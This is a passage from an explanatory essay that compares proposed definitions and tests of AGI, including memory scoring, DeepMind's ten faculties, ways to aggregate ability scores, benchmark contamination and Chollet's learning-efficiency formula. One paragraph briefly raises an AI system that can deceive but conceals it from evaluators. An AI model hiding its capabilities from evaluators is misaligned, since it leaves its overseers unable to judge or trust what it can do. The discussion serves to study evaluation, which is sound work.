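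- *Associative memory* (four points) links things that were previously unrelated, such as a voice and a name. It also includes following a user's preferences without a reminder, such as how to sign off emails.
- *Meaningful memory* (three points) is memory for the gist of a story, a film or an earlier conversation.
- *Verbatim memory* (three points) is exact recall of things like a limerick, a diagram or a set of 10 to 20 words.

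GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on all three. Their developers had fixed the weights before release, and the models lost whatever they learned from a prompt when the conversation ended. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia.

Developers can work around a model's lack of long-term memory by putting a very long record of past work into the prompt, or by having software search a store of documents and insert the relevant ones. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions", because they use a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. Long prompts take a lot of computation, and they fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. The paper suggests a memory module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as the model gains experience.

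The rules for the storage tests ban external tools, such as internet search, but leave open whether a built-in notebook that keeps notes between conversations is external. Suppose a user gives an assistant a phone number on Monday. The software saves the number to a file and inserts the file into a new prompt on Wednesday, so the assistant answers correctly. The assistant scores zero if the notebook counts as external. Otherwise, it probably earns some points for verbatim memory, though a text file would be much less help with recognising a voice.

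DeepMind's approach would count the notebook. Burnell and colleagues want to evaluate the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and because users get the whole system. They concede that this is like concluding that people become more intelligent when they are given a calculator. Including tools can also spoil a test. If a system looks up historical events on the internet, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. People in the comparison get the same tools, so the assistant with a notebook would have to compete with people who can take notes.

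### What has changed since GPT-5

In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Later systems have improved, but the scoring rules limit how much some improvements can raise their scores.

GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, so a later model that proves new theorems gets the same ten points for mathematics.

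Performance on adaptation, one part of reasoning, has clearly changed. Adaptation is worth one percentage point of the total score, and GPT-5 did not earn it. The test is a card-sorting game in which the player has to infer an unstated rule from feedback and notice when the rule changes. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as related to ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra scored almost 100% with a suitable adapter. A system that does so well there would probably win the card game too, but this would add only one point to its total.

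GPT-5 lost most of its missing points on things that people find easy, and simple tasks were still a concern at the end of 2026. In November, DeepMind launched a benchmark of 544 prompts to check whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). DeepMind also offered $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail. A pass mark below 100% doesn't ensure this kind of consistency. One of the common-sense tests in *A Definition of AGI* requires more than 85% accuracy, so a system can pass while getting about one question in seven wrong.

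### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues mention *A Definition of AGI* among the earlier efforts that, in their view, miss part of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Their own list draws on laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models, as well as research on test scores. It has eight basic faculties:

- *Perception* is taking in and processing information from the senses.
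- *Generation* is producing outputs, such as text, speech or movements.
- *Attention* is focusing on what matters and noticing unexpected changes.
- *Learning* is gaining knowledge or skills through experience, study or instruction.
- *Memory* is storing information over time and retrieving it.
- *Reasoning* is drawing valid conclusions.
- *Metacognition* is knowing about one's own thinking, and monitoring and controlling it.
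- *Executive functions* keep behaviour directed at a goal. They include planning, switching between tasks and holding back a habitual response.

The other two are *composite* faculties, which combine several of the basic ones. *Problem solving* requires perception to understand the problem, memory to find relevant knowledge, and planning and reasoning to reach a solution. *Social cognition* is the ability to interpret social information and respond appropriately.

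The list describes what a system can do and leaves open how it does it. Burnell and colleagues present it as a starting point and hypothesize that a highly capable and general system needs these ten faculties. They expect that some features of human thinking will be irrelevant to machines and that machines will have abilities that people lack.

People read with their eyes or fingertips, whereas a language model receives text directly as a sequence of symbols. Burnell and colleagues list text perception separately and suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees the same text on a page.

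### How DeepMind would test them

In the DeepMind protocol, evaluators first give the system a broad set of tasks that covers every faculty. They then give the same tasks to a large, representative sample of adults. Finally, they draw up a *cognitive profile*, which shows where the system stands among those adults on each faculty.

Burnell and colleagues set five requirements for the tasks:

- Each task should target a specific ability, so that a failure shows where the weakness is.
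- The test questions should be private, because a model that has seen the answers in training can repeat them without any reasoning.
- An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results.
- Some tasks should be easy for people and others should be very hard, since AI systems sometimes fail at things that people find easy.
- The tasks for each faculty should vary in format, because a system may be good at multiple-choice questions in particular rather than at reasoning.

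The first requirement is probably the hardest to meet. A written puzzle about what someone believes is meant to test social cognition, but it also tests reading comprehension and working memory. If a system fails, the evaluator can't tell from that puzzle alone which ability caused the failure. This is a problem of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Using many different tasks helps, because a weakness in reading should then show up in other tasks too.

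Chance also affects scores, because a generative model can give very different answers to the same question on different attempts, especially if the task has many steps. Burnell and colleagues therefore want every score to come with an estimate of its uncertainty. They also suggest using item-response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate both the difficulty of each question and the ability of whoever answers it. These models can give more weight to correct answers on harder questions.

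DeepMind's plan for comparing systems with people is stronger than that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who take many of their pass marks from existing benchmarks. But Hendrycks and colleagues scored two real models, while the DeepMind paper's three profiles are of hypothetical systems.

### The competition for missing tests

DeepMind could not simply run its protocol, because many of the tests did not exist. Burnell and colleagues found useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps in the benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the useful benchmarks were also fully public.

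DeepMind and Kaggle, a data-science competition website, therefore invited the public to design new tests between 17 March and 16 April 2026. Burnell and colleagues announced five tracks, one for each of those four faculties and one for executive functions. The prize fund was $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every track and $25,000 for each of the four best entries overall. One entrant's account, *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), explains that general benchmarks mix recall and reasoning, so it is hard to tell whether a model has solved a new problem or matched it to something in its training data.

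Turn Bench, which won a prize in the executive functions track, is meant to separate the two with simple games whose rules or goals change partway through. One of its two designers describes it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the farm games, a player can gather resources by hand each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal then shifts, and the player may have to change plans. In the battle games, the player has three creatures and has to discover which does well against which opponent. In some versions, the pattern reverses midway.

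Some of the failures look very human. In one farm game, Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, spent five days on a farm it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, concluded that it had to finish what it started, and kept building. In a battle game, the model Qwen3-30B found an ideal match-up on its third turn but spent about ten turns rechecking the alternatives. By the time it settled on a plan, the pattern had reversed, and it did not look for a new one.

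The designer attributes the second failure to both weak working memory and inflexibility, so it is hard to tell which ability the game isolates. The human comparison is also weak. All five people who tried the battle games found them trivial, but five people are far from the large, representative sample that the DeepMind protocol requires. Anyone can play the games online, so developers could train models on them.

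*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes two further limits. A model's score depends on how well the prompt brings out its ability, so no single prompt gives a clean measurement. There is also little evidence yet that doing well in such games predicts doing well at real work, a link that psychologists have studied in people for decades.

The designer also considered testing metacognition through bets. A model's statement that it is 80% confident may have no connection with how it acts, so one can instead let it choose whether to stake money on its answer. Suppose a correct answer wins one dollar and a wrong one loses *k* dollars. A player whose chance of being right is *p* can expect to gain

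*p* − *k*(1 − *p*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). If a wrong answer costs three dollars, betting pays only when the chance of being right is above 75%. A model that keeps taking this bet on questions that it gets right 40% of the time is overconfident, whatever it says about its confidence. The inference assumes that the model is trying to win as much money as it can on average and doesn't mind risk.

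The evidence about the overall winners is weaker. According to nocode.tech's opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a benchmark by Eros GenAI that measures whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The piece also repeats complaints from an online forum that another winning entry was obviously AI-generated, but offers no proof. Winning a prize does not show that a test meets DeepMind's requirements. Somebody still has to give these tests to a proper human sample, keep the questions private and have the results audited.

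### Where the two lists differ

Many of the same abilities appear in both lists under different headings.

| Ability | *A Definition of AGI* | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Mostly within long-term memory storage | A basic faculty |
| Long-term memory | Two components, storage and retrieval | One basic faculty |
| Working memory | A component | Part of executive functions |
| Social cognition | Spread over several components | A composite faculty |
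| Metacognition | No component, but four points for avoiding hallucinations | A basic faculty |
| Motor action | Left out, apart from a virtual mouse | Part of generation |
| Speed | A component | Measured separately from the faculties |

Some of these differences are only in how abilities are grouped, but the grouping matters when each heading gets its own score. Hendrycks and colleagues give planning one point out of a hundred, while DeepMind makes it a large part of one of its ten faculties.

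Burnell and colleagues distinguish learning, which is acquiring knowledge, from memory, which is keeping it. If an assistant is told that a client has moved from Leeds to York but keeps giving the Leeds address, it has failed to learn; if it gives the York address for a week and then goes back to Leeds, it has failed to remember. Either failure would lower its score for memory storage in *A Definition of AGI*.

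DeepMind's learning faculty is also broader than that of Hendrycks and colleagues. It covers forming concepts, learning associations, learning from rewards and punishments, watching others, practising, and picking up new languages, including programming languages. Hendrycks and colleagues test whether a system can retain a new procedure, such as a cipher, but not whether it improves at a skill with practice. Both lists require learning to last. Burnell and colleagues observe that many current systems learn only in training or from the prompt, and say that an AI system should be able to acquire and retain knowledge and skills over time.

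DeepMind puts much more emphasis on social abilities than *A Definition of AGI*, which gives theory of mind two points and includes a few other social abilities under common sense and image recognition. DeepMind's list adds cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception, though DeepMind notes that the last two could be harmful. Burnell and colleagues separate what a system *can* do from what it *tends* to do, so in principle an assistant trained never to deceive anyone should not score lower for its honesty. In practice, an evaluator who sees no deception may not know whether the assistant is unable to deceive or is able to but doesn't.

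*A Definition of AGI* has no component for metacognition. Its hallucination test comes closest, but a system could pass it by declining to answer when it is unsure, which requires metacognition, or by knowing nearly all the answers, which doesn't. DeepMind's list would test metacognition directly through *calibration*. If a well-calibrated system says it is 80% confident in each of a hundred answers, about 80 of them should be right.

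The lists also differ on whether AGI needs a body. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. The DeepMind list includes control of a body or robot as a kind of action, along with computer control and tool use. This fits poorly with the company's earlier Levels of AGI, which did not require a robot body. Burnell and colleagues say that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, but they make no similar exception for motor control. Whether a chatbot without a body could score highly on the generation faculty depends on how evaluators weight the tasks within it.

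### Speed of response and speed of learning

*A Definition of AGI* gives one point for each of ten speed tests, including reading, copying text, simple arithmetic, reacting to a signal, comparing two numbers and moving a pointer. A system earns the point if it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult, and any "thinking" time counts against it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each earned three points, for reading, writing and arithmetic. GPT-5 could handle images and sound, but slowly, and it often took a long time to answer in its thinking mode. Letting a model think for longer may therefore raise its reasoning score but lower its speed score.

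Burnell and colleagues agree that speed matters. A self-driving car has to spot a hazard in time, and a system that fixes a programming error in a minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. They consider speed partly cognitive, because a good strategy saves time, but they leave it off their list of cognitive faculties because it also depends on computer hardware and network connections. They recommend measuring response speed on tasks for all the listed faculties and reporting it as a separate result.

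If a company moves a model to faster chips and changes nothing else, the model gives the same answers but might pass several more speed tests. *A Definition of AGI* could then raise the model's AGI score by up to seven points if it started with GPT-5's three points for speed. Defenders of the speed component can reply that people's mental speed also depends on their physical brains, and that users care about the system they actually get. That is a good reason to measure speed, but DeepMind's separate speed result gives users the same information without counting faster hardware as greater cognitive ability.

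Neither treatment of speed covers how fast a system learns. A program may choose each move in a new board game within a tenth of a second and still need thousands of games to learn to play well.

Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to requiring a rate of learning in the card-sorting game, where a system must make fewer than 15 errors to earn the one point for adaptation. This limits how much trial and error it can use to find the rule, but only in that game. Their memory tests specify how long a system must retain something, but set no general limit on how many examples it may use to learn a skill.

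DeepMind's protocol could include such a limit. Evaluators could give people and systems the same new game, allow each 20 practice rounds, and compare how well they play afterwards. But Burnell and colleagues don't specify a number of practice rounds or a rate of improvement that an AGI must reach.

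## From ability scores to a verdict

Judging from ability scores whether a system is AGI requires an *aggregation rule*, which combines the scores into a single score or a verdict, and a check that each score means the same for a machine as for a person. Either step can change the answer. For example, GPT-5's ten scores in *A Definition of AGI* come to 57% under one aggregation rule and 0% under another.

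### Three ways to combine ten scores

GPT-5 earned 100% of the marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, 90% for general knowledge, 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, 60% for hearing, 40% each for working memory, memory retrieval and vision, 30% for speed, and 0% for memory storage.

Hendrycks and colleagues take the arithmetic mean of the ten scores, which add up to 570, so the result is 57%. A high score in one component can therefore make up for a low score in another.

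The *geometric mean* is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. One zero makes the product zero, so GPT-5's geometric mean is 0%, even though its other nine scores have a geometric mean of 58%. The *minimum* is the lowest score, which for GPT-5 is also 0%.

The three rules always agree if the pass mark is 100%. No component can score more than 100%, so the arithmetic mean reaches 100% only when every component does, and then the geometric mean and the minimum are 100% too. Hendrycks and colleagues set the pass mark at 100%, so a stricter rule would not change which systems they call AGI. It would change the intermediate scores, which people quote to show how close a model is to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage would still be badly impaired. They recommend reporting all ten component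 scores alongside the total.

### The coherence-based measure

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that an intelligence is only general if it has no critical weakness, and that the arithmetic mean hides such weaknesses. The proposed alternative starts from a formula that covers all three rules. For ten scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ and an exponent *p*, it is

*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)¹ᐟᵖ.

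At *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the minimum as *p* goes to minus infinity. Fourati averages *M*(*p*) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

Fourati used an earlier set of scores, in which GPT-5's total was 58%. The scores that total 57% give about 23%.

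The formula divides by each score when *p* is negative, so Fourati replaces every zero with a floor of one millionth of the maximum score. This raises GPT-5's geometric mean from 0% to about 15%, but that figure is arbitrary, since a floor a thousand times lower would halve it. The coherence-based measure depends much less on the floor. GPT-5 would still get about 22% on it with no floor, if *M*(*p*) were set to its limit of zero wherever *p* is zero or negative.

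A more serious problem is that the measure changes sharply in response to small changes near zero. The table applies the four rules to GPT-5's published scores and to two variations. In the first, GPT-5 earns one point out of ten for memory storage. In the second, storage and retrieval form one memory component, as they do on Google DeepMind's list, and this component counts double to keep the weights the same.

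| Rule | Published scores | One point for memory storage | Storage and retrieval merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57% | 58% | 57% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 49% | 49% |
| Minimum | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Coherence-based measure | 23% | 48% | 49% |

Gaining one point out of a hundred more than doubles GPT-5's coherence-based score. A developer might gain that point by adding a notebook that stores phone numbers, if the evaluator counts the notebook. Merging two ability headings has about the same effect, even though GPT-5 has not changed. Only the arithmetic mean does not depend on how the abilities are grouped. Anyone who uses a stricter rule must therefore justify the exact list of components, and the two main lists group abilities differently.

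The same problem occurs within each component. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning is also a sum of parts, including a zero for adaptation. Fourati calculates that a weighted geometric mean of those parts would be 19%.

It is still reasonable to penalise uneven scores, because abilities depend on one another. A person with very little working memory, for example, will struggle to reason however much they know. Fourati's comparison with other benchmarks is weaker support. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, and Fourati notes that these results are closer to GPT-5's coherence-based score of 24% than to 58%. But the coherence-based score is low mainly because GPT-5 lacks memory between sessions, which ARC-AGI-2 does not test. One point for memory storage would raise that score to 48% without changing the ARC-AGI-2 results.

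Strict rules also give odd results for people. Someone blind since birth would score zero for visual processing, so their minimum and geometric mean would also be zero, yet nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence. A defender of strict rules can reply that general intelligence requires long-term memory but not sight. That may well be right, but it has to be argued for memory specifically, because the formula treats all ten components alike.

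### Above the median at everything

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind describe possible profiles across the ten faculties rather than combining them into one number, including one in which a system scores above the human median on all ten. They expect such a system to do well in many real-world settings. They don't call it AGI, but "at least as good as the typical person at everything" is a natural reading of "human-level", which raises the question of how many people would pass.

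By definition, half of all people are above the median on any one ability. If the ten abilities were independent, the share above the median on all ten would be (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 person in 1,024.

Abilities are not independent, because people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5. One can then write a person's score on ability *i*, measured from the median, as

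*x*ᵢ = *F* + *E*ᵢ,

where *F* is shared by all ten abilities, *E*ᵢ is specific to one, and all of these are independent draws from the same bell curve centred on zero. The person is above the median on ability *i* if *E*ᵢ is greater than −*F*. To pass on all ten, −*F* has to be smaller than every one of the ten *E*s. Since −*F* follows the same bell curve, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of the eleven numbers, and it comes last with a probability of 1 in 11.

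A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for many human test batteries. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. With ten equally correlated tests, a correlation of 0.5 would make that share 55%. If the share were 40%, about 1 person in 23 would pass, and if it were 60%, about 1 in 9 would. The correlations among DeepMind's ten faculties could differ.

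If "human-level" means above the median on all ten abilities, most humans are not human-level. The median scorers on memory, attention and planning are usually different people. Burnell and colleagues describe a system with this profile as matching the capabilities of at least half of the sample, but that half can be different for each ability. If the correlations between abilities were 0.5, and a system scored exactly at the median on all ten, then out of every 11 people, one would score below the system on every ability, one would score above it on every ability, and nine would score above it on some and below it on others.

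Small changes to the rule have large effects on who passes. Under the same assumptions:

- 3 people in 11 are above the median on at least eight of the ten abilities.
- Half of all people pass on all ten if the bar for each is at about the 14th percentile.
- Only about 1 person in 100,000 reaches the 99th percentile on all ten, which is the strongest profile that Burnell and colleagues describe.

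Test errors make the rule even harder to meet. If a system really is above the median on all ten faculties, but each test has an independent 10% chance of placing it below, it will pass all ten only 35% of the time.

A system at the 45th percentile on one ability and far above the median on the rest is no more uneven than most people, though one can reasonably hold a machine to a higher standard, particularly if it is to do many people's jobs. GPT-5's zero for memory storage is unlike ordinary human unevenness, because nearly every healthy adult can remember something new for two days. Requiring a low minimum on each ability and a higher average across them would come closer to what people mean by "human-level" than requiring the median on everything.

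### Contamination and other ways a score can mislead

All of these calculations assume that the scores measure the abilities they are named after. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that hardly anyone cares about a model's score on a particular mathematics benchmark except as evidence of whether the model can do mathematics.

*Contamination* weakens test scores as evidence of ability. It happens when test questions, or very similar ones, get into a model's training data, which may include most of the public internet. The model can then recall answers instead of working them out. Hendrycks and colleagues advise evaluators to rephrase the questions or use new ones of the same kind. If a model's score falls sharply when only the wording changes, the original score overstated its ability.

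Such falls also have causes other than contamination. Kearns cites several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which trivial changes, such as new names in an arithmetic problem, greatly shifted models' scores. Wrong answer keys and selective reporting by developers can distort scores too. Using many benchmarks for each ability reduces the effect of random errors, but not of a fault that all the benchmarks share.

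### Measurement invariance

Even without contamination, a test can measure different things in people and machines. Psychologists face a similar problem when they give one test to two groups of people. A vocabulary-heavy reasoning test, for example, may measure reasoning in native English speakers but mostly English proficiency in recent immigrants.

The test has *measurement invariance* if people with the same level of the ability get the same score on average, whichever group they belong to. In the factor model from the last section, with a starting level *τ* added, the score is

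*x* = *τ* + *λF* + *e*,

where *F* is the ability, *λ* is how strongly the score depends on it, and *e* is everything else. If *λ* differs between the groups, the test reflects the ability more strongly in one than in the other. If only *τ* differs, the test is harder for one group at every level of ability. To compare the two groups' scores directly, a researcher needs both numbers to be the same.

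Counting how often the letter "r" appears in a paragraph mainly tests a literate adult's attention. A language model receives text in chunks that often contain several letters, and Burnell and colleagues mention models' trouble with spelling as a sign that this process loses information. A model's low score could therefore reflect how it reads, and be weak evidence about its attention. A high score can also mislead. Reciting a long list of capital cities takes a person years of study and some effort, so it is evidence of their memory and education, but in a model it mostly shows what was in the training data.

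To test invariance, researchers would need item-by-item answers from many people and many models. They often lack the human answers because many benchmarks have no human baseline. The model answers are a problem too, because many models are closely related, trained by the same few companies on overlapping data. Until someone runs this test, it is safer to read "97th percentile in reasoning" as a score on a set of puzzles than as a claim that the system reasons better than 97% of people.

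### Is there a general factor in AI scores?

People's scores on nearly all cognitive tests correlate positively, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor, *g*. If AI systems had such a factor for similar reasons, strong results on a few tests would be good evidence of ability on the rest.

Several studies have looked for a single general factor in language models' test scores. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) reports three factors instead, interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting text). The study had few models, so it used two kinds of factor analysis as a check. Later studies with more models mostly found a single dominant factor. It accounted for about 66% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac (2023), *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, which Krakauer describes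 as covering 591 models and 12 benchmarks. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), the figure was 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

These shares are higher than the 40–60% typical of people, but they don't show that language models have more general intelligence. If children aged four to fourteen took tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and running, older children would tend to score higher on all three, and a factor analysis would find a strong general factor that mostly reflected age. Similarly, newer and larger language models tend to be better at everything, partly because developers build each one to improve on the last.

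Across 19 models with results on five benchmarks, Krakauer found that the main component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. It still accounted for 77% after he subtracted the part of each score that release date predicted. So release date explains some of the general factor but not most of it.

Model size may explain much of the rest. Kearns finds that the dominant factor in a large set of leaderboard results seems to be a stand-in for size (the number of adjustable weights). When Kearns instead let size influence a model's abilities, and the abilities influence its scores with some measurement error, the dominant factor disappeared. This analysis also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an earlier method, which condenses a model's known scores into a few numbers and uses them to predict its other scores. Ilić and Gignac had also found that models with more weights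 scored higher, with diminishing returns. They concluded that the scores are better evidence of general *achievement* than of general intelligence, much as a school exam shows what someone has learned but not how easily they learned it.

Newer models also show signs of becoming more specialised. In Krakauer's data, the main component's share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. But the later group contains only four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm a second factor.

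Krakauer also reports that once the general factor is removed, the five benchmarks correlate negatively on average, at −0.24, and interprets this as specialisation hidden beneath that factor. But an average near this value is nearly automatic. After subtracting what five scores have in common, the remainders must add up to about zero, so some are high when others are low. If the five remainders are equally variable, their average correlation is −0.25 whatever the models are like. The pairs that still correlated positively are more informative. These were competition mathematics with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with coding.

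None of these analyses can detect an ability that every model lacks, even if they find a perfect general factor. When every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary and so cannot correlate with anything. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage, though their mathematics scores differed enormously. An evaluator who relied on a general factor and skipped the memory tests would have missed the largest gap in both models' abilities.

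### The model or the whole system

A score also depends on the *harness*, the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and stored information, and decides when to call it again. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from the same model in different harnesses.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to know what the model itself can do, so they object to long prompts as a substitute for memory. In their view, internet search also hides two separate weaknesses: the model can't reliably recall facts it has learned, and it keeps no record of its own experiences, a record that a search engine doesn't provide.

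Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the system as people will use it, with all its built-in parts. Besides giving practical reasons, they compare the system to the brain, which also consists of distinct modules working together. We judge whether a person has a good memory without testing the hippocampus separately. On this view, a memory can sit in the weights or in a file, as long as the system can use it.

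The comparison holds only if the file works as memory, which Downes (2026) doubts in *What is agent memory?*. In a person, Downes writes, "the model is the memory", and learning never stops. People also use external stores, such as sticky notes and textbooks, but these supplement a brain that keeps changing.

Some evidence suggests that a simple memory store can do harm. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites a study of AI agents whose stored facts later became false. An agent that only added to its notes scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31. Presumably the first agent kept acting on out-of-date notes. It might have passed a test of recalling last week's phone number, yet done worse than an agent with no memory once the number changed.

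This is a reason to make the tests harder rather than to ban the notebook. If a memory test included corrections, things to forget, and skills that are hard to write down, a crude store would fail, and any store that passed would deserve its score. Evaluators could also run the test with and without the added parts and publish both results. A claim about a product would need the result with those parts, since that is what a customer gets. To claim that "the model" is AGI, a developer would need the result without them, which shows how much of the score comes from the model.

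### A system that proves theorems

In November 2026, the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in the late 2000s. The conjecture is about polynomials of limited degree whose variables are 0 or 1 and whose values stay between 0 and 1. Roughly, if such a polynomial varies a fair amount, at least one variable must have a noticeable effect on it, however many variables there are. It follows that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

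According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system ran instances of a non-public Anthropic model and completed a proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, lists AI proofs from the same month of the Riemann hypothesis and of the exact exponent of matrix multiplication.

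An open conjecture is in one way an ideal test, because no earlier proof exists that could leak into the training data. The system's proof built on earlier ideas by human mathematicians, as most proofs do, but the system could not have copied it. This makes the proof much better evidence of reasoning than a high score on a public benchmark.

The proof is a poor measurement in other ways. It cannot be converted to a percentile, because no representative sample of adults has tried the problem and almost all of them would score zero. A list of solved problems also leaves out the failures. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, was surprised that OpenAI's large release of proofs in October did not include this one, and assumed that the company had tried. The proof also does not show how much the harness contributed compared with the model, and Aaronson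 does not know.

Suppose the model's weights stay fixed and the system keeps nothing when a run ends, so it scores 0% on long-term memory storage in *A Definition of AGI*. Suppose also, generously, that it gets full marks on the other nine components. Its arithmetic mean is then 90%, its geometric mean and minimum are 0%, and its coherence-based score is about 38%. It fails any rule that requires the median, or even the 14th percentile, on every ability.

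Someone who thinks this absurd can point to people with amnesia. A mathematician who could no longer form new memories, but could still solve a deep problem in three days of continuous work, would seem as intelligent as before. This is a good argument that intelligence does not require memory storage, but it is less persuasive against Hendrycks and colleagues, whose standard is the versatility of a well-educated adult. The mathematician could not learn a new colleague's name or take over a project that changed from week to week, and would need help with many ordinary jobs.

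A supporter of whole-system testing might deny that the system forgets. PSI reports that it set the system to work on related problems after the first proof, and that the system improved the original result twice while doing so. Mathematicians also rely on written proofs rather than remembering every line. If a later run can read an earlier run's files, the whole system has kept something, even if the model has not.

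A stored proof records only one result, but a mathematician who finishes a hard proof usually gets better at finding others. To test whether a system improves in this way, an evaluator could let it work on one problem and, a week later, start a new run on a related problem that the old proof does not answer. The evaluator would give the same related problem to a copy without the earlier experience. If the experienced system needs fewer attempts, it has learned something from its work. The evaluator could then delete the system's notes and repeat the comparison on another problem, to find out whether the model itself had learned anything or the improvement came only from the notes.

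## Learning efficiency as the definition of intelligence

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at turning what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. Even a high score on a fixed test doesn't show how much a system gains from its experience. François Chollet, then at Google, later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of learning efficiency. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can" using no more resources than a person would.

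### Why skill alone is not enough

Chollet's argument starts with people, for whom skill is good evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things.

His second premise is that this inference fails for machines, because developers can give a system more skill without making it better at learning. One way is to build in knowledge. If an engineer solves a puzzle and writes the solution into a program, Chollet considers the program no more intelligent than the ink and paper that record a proof. The other way is to add data. Chollet imagines a program that stores a good response to each of a vast number of situations and handles a new situation by using the response stored for the most similar one. With enough examples, it could master any video game, but it would be no better at handling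 anything unlike those examples.

A high score on a task that the developers knew about in advance does not show how well a system learns. Chollet concludes that no single task can demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is to learn many unfamiliar things. A tester also has to account for what the system knew beforehand, how much practice it had, and how far the test differs from the practice.

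Chollet distinguishes the process of intelligence from its product. The researchers who wrote a chess program used their intelligence to write it, and the program contains only the result. He says that some people who follow AI confuse the two when they complain that, whenever a program masters something difficult, critics decide it didn't require intelligence after all.

The premise about data is an empirical claim, and it looks weaker now than in 2019. Chollet allowed then that later neural networks might generalise better, but said a high score alone wouldn't demonstrate it. The foundation now accepts that models trained to reason at length can adapt to tasks some distance from their training. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on that premise, because a tester still can't tell from the score alone how much of it came from learning.

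Chollet agrees that skill is the right measure when a system only has to do one known job. An insurer that processes a fixed set of forms, for example, has no reason to care how its software became good at them. Learning efficiency matters when the work changes in ways the developers did not plan for.

### The formula

Chollet makes the definition precise with *algorithmic complexity*. The complexity H(*s*) of a piece of information *s* is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. H(*s* | *k*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *s* from the input *k*, so it is small if *k* already contains most of *s*.

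Take a task, such as a new board game, and a level of skill *θ* that counts as having learned it. Let *S* be the shortest program that plays at that level, *K* the system before any practice, and *R* the shortest program that does as well as possible in the practice situations. The main terms are then:

- *Priors*, *P* = (H(*S*) − H(*S* | *K*)) / H(*S*). This is the share of the solution that the system has from the start.
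- *Experience*, *E*. This is the relevant information in the practice that is still new to the system. At each step it equals H(*S* | *K*ₜ) − H(*S* | *K*ₜ, *d*ₜ), where *K*ₜ is the system at that step and *d*ₜ is the data it receives. Chollet adds up all the steps and divides by H(*S*).
- *Generalisation difficulty*, *GD* = H(*S* | *R*, *K*) / H(*S*). This is the share of the solution that is still missing when one has both the original system and the best program for the practice situations. (Chollet's wording describes the share that the practice program explains, but his formula gives the share that it doesn't.)
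- *Scope*. This is the set of tasks over which one measures intelligence. Each task has a weight *ω*, which expresses how much the tester values it.

The intelligence of the system over that scope is

*I* = average over tasks of [ *ω* · *θ* · Σ *p*(*C*) · *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ].

The sum covers every course of practice *C* that brings the system to the required skill, and *p*(*C*) is the probability of that course. A system that reaches the required skill only half the time therefore scores about half as much as one that always reaches it.

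### Two learners with the same final skill

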